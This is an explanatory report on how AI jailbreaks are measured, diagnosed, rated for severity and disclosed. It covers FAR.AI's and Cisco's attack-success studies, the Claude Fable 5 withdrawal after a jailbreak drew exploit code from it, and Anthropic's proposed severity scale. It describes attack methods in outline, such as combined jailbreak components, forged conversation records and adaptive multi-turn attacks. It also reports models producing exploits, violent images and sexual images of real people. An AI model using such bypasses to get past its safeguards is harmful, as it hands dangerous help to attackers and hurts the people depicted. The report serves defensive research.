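In July 2026, FAR.AI published a much larger test that can be repeated on each new model. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 to more than $14,000.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers collected and adapted 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from published research, public code and online forums. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample of 1,500 combinations. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

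The researchers assembled 360 dangerous requests that language models had generated, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state a harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave. Outside experts reviewed the technical half. They disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where some requests could also have legitimate uses, but the models refused nearly all the requests in these fields when the researchers asked without a jailbreak. Without this baseline, the researchers could not tell whether a chatbot answered because of the jailbreak or would have answered anyway.

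Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination had to pass three stages, separately for each model and field. It first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on three quarters of all 72. The small first stage probably eliminated few good candidates, because a jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests would fail it by chance only about 3% of the time.

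| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates qualified, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An experienced attacker might therefore need only one or two attempts and pay less than the random-search prices. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that those prices are probably too low for someone without FAR.AI's software, because they assumed that the attacker already has it.

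According to FAR.AI's technical report, $58 was enough to develop a jailbreak for Grok that was universal in at least one field, and most of those found at random worked in only one. FAR.AI's announcement makes the stronger claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field tested. None of the expert's candidates was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, although ten had worked on the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3.

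Three automated judges scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a reply counted as a success only if all three agreed. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the judges counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. The misses are probably concentrated in particular kinds of reply, since hundreds of candidates did reach 75%, but FAR.AI's counts are still more likely to be too low than too high.

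The problem is worst in biology, where the judges missed about a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, even one that always worked would score below the threshold. Ten jailbreaks still qualified on Grok 4.3, but strict scoring may explain part of the apparent improvement in Grok 4.5.

The prohibited replies may have been inaccurate. The people who labelled them were experienced testers but not weapons experts, and, unlike in GAO's tests, nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Timm and colleagues reply that recent research finds little loss of ability in the strongest models when they are jailbroken. They also doubt such a loss could explain the large gap between the models.

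FAR.AI calls all its attacks jailbreaks, but its collection includes techniques that change the system prompt or invent earlier messages. These would count as application-level manipulation in a consumer product where users cannot normally edit the system prompt or earlier messages. The technical report describes each test as a single user message, sometimes with prewritten follow-ups, so it is unclear how much these techniques contributed to the successful attacks.

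Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a reasonable criticism of the ranking, which weights every universal jailbreak equally, but a less persuasive defence of Gemini's safeguards, because FAR.AI tested only dangerous fields and two competing models withstood the same attacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposed scoring system that would account for severity.

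The zeros for Claude and GPT mean that no candidate reached FAR.AI's threshold, but some individual requests may still have succeeded. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because running enough of them would have been too expensive. It acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against well-protected models.

### When the attacker adapts

People rarely give up after one refusal. Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could change approach after each reply. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 470 attacks within conversations. The attacks relied on wording and did not manipulate an application.

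The success rate in conversations ranged from 8% to 88%. The table shows seven of the models, with figures rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
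| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

In single-prompt tests, GPT-5.4 was almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5, but in conversations, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

Amazon's models surprisingly showed the opposite pattern. An attacker in a conversation can always begin with the best single prompt, so extra turns shouldn't make a bypass harder. The most likely explanation is that Cisco's two sets of attacks differed in content or difficulty. The gap between the columns would then reflect those differences as well as the effect of a longer conversation.

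Cisco counts successful attacks rather than successful conversations, and each conversation contained almost five attacks on average. If a quarter of the attacks succeeded, the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from about a quarter to 100%. Small differences between models are also unreliable. Six of the 15 models had success rates between 11% and 14%, each with a margin of error of about three percentage points, or more if attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed together.

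Turning on reasoning cut the success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast roughly in half. Deployers choose this setting, so two products built on the same model could have very different levels of protection, and users may not know which setting a product uses. Conley and Chang want developers to publish the safety effects of such settings. They also warn that their results describe the models, not finished products with their own system prompts and filters.

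Press coverage sometimes missed these distinctions. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* presents the range of 8% to 88% alongside an account of Cisco researchers obtaining information about biological weapons, but the range covers many kinds of content. In the single-prompt tests, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates. Cisco also chose difficult prompts, so its figures do not show how often ordinary users receive prohibited content.

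### Results for newer models

Developers had replaced most of these models by late 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, includes some of their successors. It uses single prompts and conversations to estimate the chance that a jailbreak attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its estimate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Its estimate for biological weapons was 6.2% for Gemini.

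These rates are low for one attempt, but 20 independent attempts would give a 25% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and a 69% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). A chatbot that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. The index combines four public tests with one that applies common jailbreak techniques.

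F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, published by a security company, place Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models, which gives a very different impression of Grok from FAR.AI's ranking. xAI may have improved its safeguards since Grok 4.5, or F5's attacks may be easier for Grok to resist. Testing both versions with both methods would help separate these explanations.

### Why the numbers do not form one ranking

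The main tests differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| | GAO | FAR.AI | Cisco | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it tested | Live platforms | Models through their APIs | Models without a deployer's own filters | Newly released models |
| Requests | Two attack scenarios | 360 requests in five dangerous fields | Many kinds of prohibited content | Chemical and biological weapons, in the results given here |
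| Attacker | People who worked until they had a plan | Fixed prompts | Fixed prompts and adaptive conversations | Single prompts and conversations |
| What it reports | Whether each platform produced a viable plan | Number and cost of universal jailbreaks | Share of attacks that succeeded | Chance of success in one attempt |

GAO obtained a plan from all four platforms, including ChatGPT and Claude, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on recent models from the same companies. Both results can be correct because GAO needed only one success and could keep trying, whereas FAR.AI required a fixed technique to work on most of a long list of requests. A technique that worked once in a hundred attempts might have been enough for GAO but would not have passed FAR.AI's first stage. The companies had also released newer models between GAO's tests in the spring and FAR.AI's final tests in July.

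For the same reason, nobody can convert Cisco's 25% for GPT-5.4 into a price, or compare it directly with the 1.4% that Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model may well be safer, but the tests also differ in content, attacks and scoring. To measure any improvement, a tester would have to run the same attacks on both models under the same conditions.

Although FAR.AI and Cisco tested different model versions with different methods, both found the Grok and Gemini models more vulnerable than those from Anthropic and OpenAI. This rough agreement is better evidence than either set of numbers alone, but F5's ranking shows that the pattern may not hold for later versions.

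MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, attributes part of the difficulty to inconsistent sets of attacks, since two organisations may both claim to test resistance to jailbreaks but use different techniques. It proposes that testers classify each attack by how it works, document how they generated it, and run the same request with and without the attack. It also recommends checking the automated judge separately on each type of attack, because a good average score can hide a type that the judge consistently misses.

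### Finding the layer that failed

A success rate measures the combined result of every layer the request reached. To fix a bypass, the developer or deployer needs to know which layer could have stopped it and why that layer didn't. Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the model from refusals by the developer's API, which partly shows outsiders where a request was blocked. Finding out which layer failed when a request gets through requires the logs.

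Suppose a tester gets the shoe shop's chatbot to grant an unpublished discount, even though a classifier checks every reply. The following records would help to explain it:

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| All the text sent to the model, with its labels | Did the model receive a false conversation record, a hostile review or an outdated system prompt? |
| The model's version and settings | Which model answered, and was reasoning turned on? |
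| What each classifier examined, its score and its threshold for blocking | Did the classifier run, and how close did it come to blocking the reply? |
| The reply before and after each check, with times | Did a check act too late, or did the application ignore it? |
| The account's permissions | Did this customer have looser restrictions than others? |

When a customer receives a reply that should have been blocked, the classifier's log entry alone can change the diagnosis. If the classifier scored the reply as acceptable, it needs better training or more information. If it scored the reply as prohibited, the application has a software fault. If there is no entry, the classifier probably never ran, so retraining it wouldn't help.

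Logs show what happened, but they may not show which part of it mattered. For that, the shop has to replay the conversation in a private copy of the application, changing one component at a time. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Version of the conversation | Discounts granted in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| Exactly as it happened, with a forged offer in the record | 40 |
| True record restored, same final message | 2 |
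| Forged record kept, final message in ordinary wording | 35 |
| Forged record kept, reply check able to consult the sales records | 0 |

The bypass in this example was mainly application-level manipulation, because it depended mostly on the forged record and little on the tester's wording. The last row shows that the reply check could have stopped the bypass if the check had had access to independent information.

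A conversation that bypassed the safety layers has to be replayed many times because models can respond differently to the same text. If a bypass works 5% of the time, it takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so a developer that tries only a few could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had fixed the problem. The model and classifier versions must also stay the same between replays. If the developer updates both and the bypass then fails, the developer can't tell which update helped.

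Changing one component can also give an incomplete answer when several layers share a weakness. Suppose the model and the reply check both trust the forged record. Correcting the record for the reply check alone would stop the discount, and correcting it for the model alone might too. Each test would seem to show that one layer was responsible, although both failed. The shop would have to test each correction separately and then both together, just as Alotaibi and Ahmed compared individual safeguards with combinations.

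Outside testers can repeat their messages, compare a plain request with a disguised one, and try the same request through the API and the consumer product. If the API gives a prohibited answer and the product doesn't, something in the product probably stopped it, though a different model version or system prompt could also explain the difference. Testers cannot turn off individual classifiers or recover the documents that the application retrieved. The company may also have changed its filters or flagged the tester's account between attempts.

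Even the company that holds the logs may be unable to complete an investigation. For example, if an investigation of one of Anthropic's most capable models starts after the 30-day storage period, there may be nothing left to replay. Testers may also have no formal way to request an investigation, since most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Testers can improve their chances of a useful answer by recording the time, account, product version and full conversation for every attempt, including failed ones. The company can use the failed attempts to calculate a success rate and to compare the logs of a request it blocked with those of a similar one it missed.

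## How serious is a particular bypass, and who decides?

A developer that knows which safety layer failed must still decide how urgently to repair it and whether to keep the product running in the meantime. Others may disagree with its judgement. In June 2026, one jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for almost three weeks. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models.

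### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic describes the method as prompting alone, so this was a jailbreak rather than a manipulation of the application. The episode matters mainly because the people involved disagreed about how serious it was.

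| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government, which had learned of Amazon's report, applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new classifier |

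The order required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. The order would even have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

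Export controls were poorly suited to a jailbreak. They restrict who may have a technology, so the order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but not a foreign security engineer at an American bank. The partial return of access in late June also depended on who the users were. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards.

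### The case for each side

The Trump administration said it acted on national security grounds, because it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports that fear, since the company says it is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. By 12 June, three days after the release, the government knew that someone had got past them. Officials could reasonably have worried that the same technique would go further than Amazon had taken it. Unlike an attack on a power grid, a restriction could also be undone, and officials later lifted it.

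Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not unlocked those abilities. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreign users from an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

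These tests are good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that uncovers easy flaws in one program might uncover harder ones in another. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe in its announcement how widely it tried the technique on other software, how many attempts each weaker model had, or how much guidance each received. A model told which file contains a flaw has a much easier job than one that must search a whole program.

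Anthropic also described what Amazon had obtained as routine defensive work. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use, which make that description a little harder to accept:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
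| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow it |

The vulnerabilities that Amazon found belong in the low-risk category if other models could find them too. But writing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It is fair to call the practice "routine", since defenders write small demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real, but by these categories the jailbreak still seems to have produced at least one kind of behaviour that the classifiers should have stopped. Anthropic's better argument for calling the jailbreak minor is that even Haiku 4.5 could do the same.

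Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards as they were before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed with the company that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This suggests that the order was an overreaction, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in July, but that is weaker evidence of an overreaction because FAR.AI tested the repaired version and did not count narrow jailbreaks.

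Both sides had other reasons for their positions. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a finding that its main product was dangerous would have been expensive.

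When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. It is unclear from this whether officials had decided the jailbreak was less serious than they feared, or still thought it serious but were satisfied with the repair.

### The cost of the repair

The new classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic did not publish how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh the added interruptions against the protection. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so some of the added interruptions affected people doing work that the company wants to allow.

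Despite the 99% figure, the repair probably did little to keep attackers from finding and demonstrating the flaws in Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, a user stopped by the classifier could still get the same result.

The repair would have achieved much more if the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. A developer might accept thousands of interrupted debugging sessions to keep users from finding such flaws, but very few to block something that Haiku 4.5 can also do. Anthropic and the government therefore had to agree on how serious the jailbreak was before they could judge whether the repair was worthwhile, and they had no common method for deciding.

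### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for a jailbreak that poses no real risk, through low, medium and high severity, to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

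An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures, which Anthropic calls axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Results that other tools or weaker models can also produce | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
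| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted finder keeps | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the model's output would help someone who is already an expert in hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but then produces expert-level attacks would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. If the model produces a hundred supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, capability gain falls, because the attacker needs their own expertise to identify those three.

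The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level.

Adding makes sense if each point stands for a multiple. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is the product of the four factors:

risk = gain × breadth × ease × discoverability

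Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

If each point on an axis means, say, three times as much risk, adding the points gives the same ranking as multiplying the factors. The special rule for zero also follows from the formula, because if a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the product is zero whatever the other three factors are.

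Adding the scores only works if a point is worth about the same on every axis. Capability gain is scored up to 4. If the other axes are too, a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly, but works instantly on many targets and is public, might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that produces expert-level attacks on many targets, but takes great skill to use and is still secret, might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. Many security officials would worry more about the second one, particularly if they thought a foreign intelligence service had the necessary skill.

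Assessors can partly correct this problem by raising the calculated level, which is a minimum. They may do so if, for instance, the jailbreak has already produced one extremely damaging result, no repair is likely soon, or it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another known weakness. In the illustration, they could raise the secret jailbreak's level but could not lower the public one's, even if everyone agreed it was too high.

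The rule against lowering a score is presumably there to stop a company from explaining away an inconvenient result, but it doesn't prevent a low score at the start. Someone who wanted a mild rating could give a zero for capability gain, which ends the calculation immediately.

If weaker models could do everything in the report on the Amazon jailbreak, as Anthropic says, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. An official who accepted the scale but suspected that the technique would work on harder targets would have given it a higher score. With the scale, both sides would at least have seen what they disagreed about and that they might settle it by trying the technique on flaws the weaker models had failed to find.

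Such a test takes time. On 12 June, nobody had compared Fable 5's results with those of other models, and the review took about two weeks. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a banking system, Anthropic promises to begin temporary repairs immediately "upon confirmation of severity". A report that may turn out to be trivial or critical is harder to handle, because the company or the government has to act before anyone can calculate a reliable score.

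### How the same behaviour can change its score

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in free logging software that many other programs used. It became public in December 2021. In two of the hypothetical versions, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have done so at the time. The jailbreak receives a serious rating because it would give an attacker access to a vast number of systems that nobody else knew how to enter.

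In another version, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, when the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that the jailbreak would add nothing to what an attacker can already do with scanners and existing models. The level therefore falls to CJS-0. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because that rule applies to a single assessment. Someone assessing the jailbreak again years later would compare it with the tools of that time.

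The 2021 versions also show why assessors need the power to raise a score. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it would find just one vulnerability. But Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, and Log4Shell would have fitted that description well in 2021.

### Problems with a moving baseline

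Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense when judging a single jailbreak. If an attacker can download a free scanner that finds the same flaw, blocking Claude from finding it protects hardly anyone and hinders people who want to fix it. Anthropic also argues that finding and responsibly publishing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

Scoring a jailbreak by comparing it with what other models already provide can be misleading for the industry as a whole. Suppose ten companies each release a model that anyone can jailbreak into giving the same dangerous help. Each company can truthfully say that the other nine models provide that help, and score its own jailbreak at zero. Every score is then lower than it would be if only one model had the weakness, even though the public is in more danger.

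This worry is realistic because safeguards differ as much as FAR.AI's July tests indicated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If an assessor counts help from a jailbroken rival model as already available, one company's weak safeguards excuse another's. If the assessor counts only the help rivals give without a jailbreak, the score leaves out help that attackers can get for a few hundred dollars. The assessor could report both scores, since the first indicates how much difference fixing this bypass would make and the second how much the industry still has to fix.

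The assessor also influences the baseline by choosing how hard to test other models. A weaker model that fails to find a flaw in one attempt may find it in fifty, or after a hint. Testing these models harder lowers the capability gain attributed to the jailbreak, so a developer that wants a low score has a reason to do it. A fair comparison would give every model the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same guidance.

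The capability gain criterion also focuses on experts. Anthropic considers whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices, but a small improvement for very many novices could do more damage than a large one for a few experts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. That would give some weight to the help GAO obtained in its covert tests, which was mainly speed, but much would depend on how generously the assessor interpreted "materially".

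Discoverability creates a different problem, because the score depends on what the finder does. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on this axis, and the same jailbreak can receive the full score after publication. Publication usually increases short-term risk, but the low score beforehand is only justified if nobody else has found the jailbreak, which a developer often can't know. Scoring this way could also penalise researchers unfairly. If a company does nothing for six months and the researcher then publishes, the researcher appears responsible for the higher severity score.

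### Harms outside the scale

The draft covers only part of cybersecurity. Anthropic leaves out fraud without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, cheating in computer games, and tricks that reveal Claude's system prompt, which Anthropic already publishes. Other classifiers handle some of these, and some are not considered harmful. The scale also doesn't grade sexual images of real people, encouragement of self-harm, graphic violence or hate speech, although the public is more likely to encounter these than an AI-written exploit.

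Adding new examples wouldn't be enough to extend it. Other software could already produce sexual images of real people when Grok began making them from clothed photographs, so an assessor who scored capability gain in the same way might give Grok's edits a zero and look no further, despite evidence that it had made such images in enormous numbers. The woman in the photograph suffers the same harm whether or not another program could have made the picture. Mindgard's violent ChatGPT images did harm directly, by distressing the person who saw them. When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, there may be no attacker, so it's irrelevant to ask how easily one could learn the technique.

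A severity scale for these cases would have to start with how badly the output hurts people, how many it affects, whether they consented, and whether anyone can remove the material afterwards. How easily users can get the output would still matter. Grok's edits needed only a plain request, which is a large part of why there were so many.

Ordinary software ratings cannot fill the gap either. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems that security teams have used for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use the flaw in the next 30 days. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation answers a series of questions to decide, for example, whether to repair the flaw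 immediately or at the next scheduled update.

CVSS measures damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data and systems. It suits the flaw that let visitors forge a chatbot's conversation record, because the forgery makes stored data inaccurate. It does not measure harm from what the chatbot then writes. A bypass that combines a forged record with clever wording might therefore need one score for the software flaw and another for the chatbot's output.

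The three older systems also separate factors that CJS combines. Capability gain and breadth mostly measure how bad an attack would be, as in CVSS, while ease and discoverability mostly measure how soon one is likely, as in EPSS. Adding them gives one convenient number, but a mild problem that is already spreading can then score the same as a grave one that may never be used outside a laboratory. A company should probably fix the mild problem quickly and tell its users, but warn the government privately about the grave one. The right decision also depends on who is making it, a factor built into SSVC. A hospital and a games company that use the same model might respond differently to the same score.

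### Who assigns the score

Developers are usually the first to assess a jailbreak in their own products, and they have the logs, the model and the staff to do it well. They also have a reason to score it low, because a high score means emergency repairs, annoyed customers and, after June 2026, a possible government order. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly when it identifies "significant" jailbreaks, but Anthropic initially judges which ones are significant.

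Outside researchers have limited influence on these judgements. Adam Gleave, a co-author of the AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He therefore has better contacts than most people who find a jailbreak. Even so, the article describes uneven treatment, in which companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A published scale would help because researchers could score a bypass themselves and ask the company to explain any difference.

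The government itself judged the Fable 5 jailbreak serious, or at least acted as if it were, before the technical review. An official who underestimates a jailbreak may be blamed for an attack, while an unnecessary ban mostly hurts the company and its users. Officials therefore have reasons to rate severity too high, just as companies have reasons to rate it too low. CAISI or another tester outside the company could reduce both problems by running the technique and the baseline models under the same conditions and publishing the score without the method. However, CAISI is part of the department whose secretary announced the relaxation of the controls, so it would not be wholly independent of the government in a dispute like this one.

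By November 2026 the idea had spread from Anthropic and its partners to a wider industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. Ferreira reported on 10 November that it had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft, so the Forum's system probably grew out of it. The system was still a proposal, and the Forum's backing does not commit any government to use the scores.

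The same companies may also supervise the use of such standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A joint body could stop each company from interpreting the scale to suit itself. It would do less to prevent errors that benefit all its members, such as a generous baseline that lowers everyone's scores.

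Microsoft, which is helping to draft the severity scale, wants governments to have the final say over standards. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for governments to set safety and robustness standards that build on what the industry has already developed. Under that arrangement, companies could keep developing the severity scale, but a government would decide what a developer must do when a jailbreak reaches CJS-3 or CJS-4.

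## How are failures reported and made public?

Amazon, Check Point and Mindgard all found bypasses in other companies' products, so the repairs depended on a report reaching someone who could make them. People who find conventional software flaws can usually rely on coordinated disclosure, a practice that companies and security researchers settled on decades ago. But someone who gets a chatbot to produce prohibited content may have nowhere to report it, or may first have to promise never to make the discovery public.

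### From discovery to publication

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a researcher who finds a flaw in Claude's website, such as one that lets a user read another user's conversations, should stop testing once they have proved the flaw exists, then send Anthropic its location and the evidence needed to reproduce it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, check it, and repair a confirmed flaw as far as it can. The researcher may publish the flaw or tell anyone else about it only after Anthropic gives written notice. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith, a protection known as safe harbour.

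The same policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but a researcher who finds wording that makes Claude give dangerous instructions can't be sure that safe harbour applies, and may have broken Anthropic's usage rules just by testing the wording.

A jailbreak is also harder to reproduce, because it may work only sometimes and only in some versions of a product. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted the people who use them. Developers said they need to know the model's version, its settings and the product through which the finder reached it, but most forms identify the model only by name. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53.

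Jailbreaks differ most from software flaws after they are fixed. Once users have a fix for a software flaw, its details are of little use to an attacker. After a developer blocks a jailbreak, a slightly different wording may still work, as Mindgard found with violent images from ChatGPT. Publishing the original can then help people find the variants, so it is hard to decide when to publish.

Many companies avoid these difficulties by excluding jailbreaks from their programmes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 48 of them mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

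| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven described the excluded behaviour as normal for a model. Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving companies in their sample. Most concerned harmful content, whereas the companies' policies focused on technical flaws, so reporting channels are weakest for the failures that most often become public.

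### Bypasses that fall between two teams

A bypass that relies on manipulating the application may not qualify under either set of rules. Suppose a visitor to the shoe shop's website forges the conversation record and uses it to get dangerous instructions from the chatbot. The shop bought its chat plugin from one company and rents the model from another.

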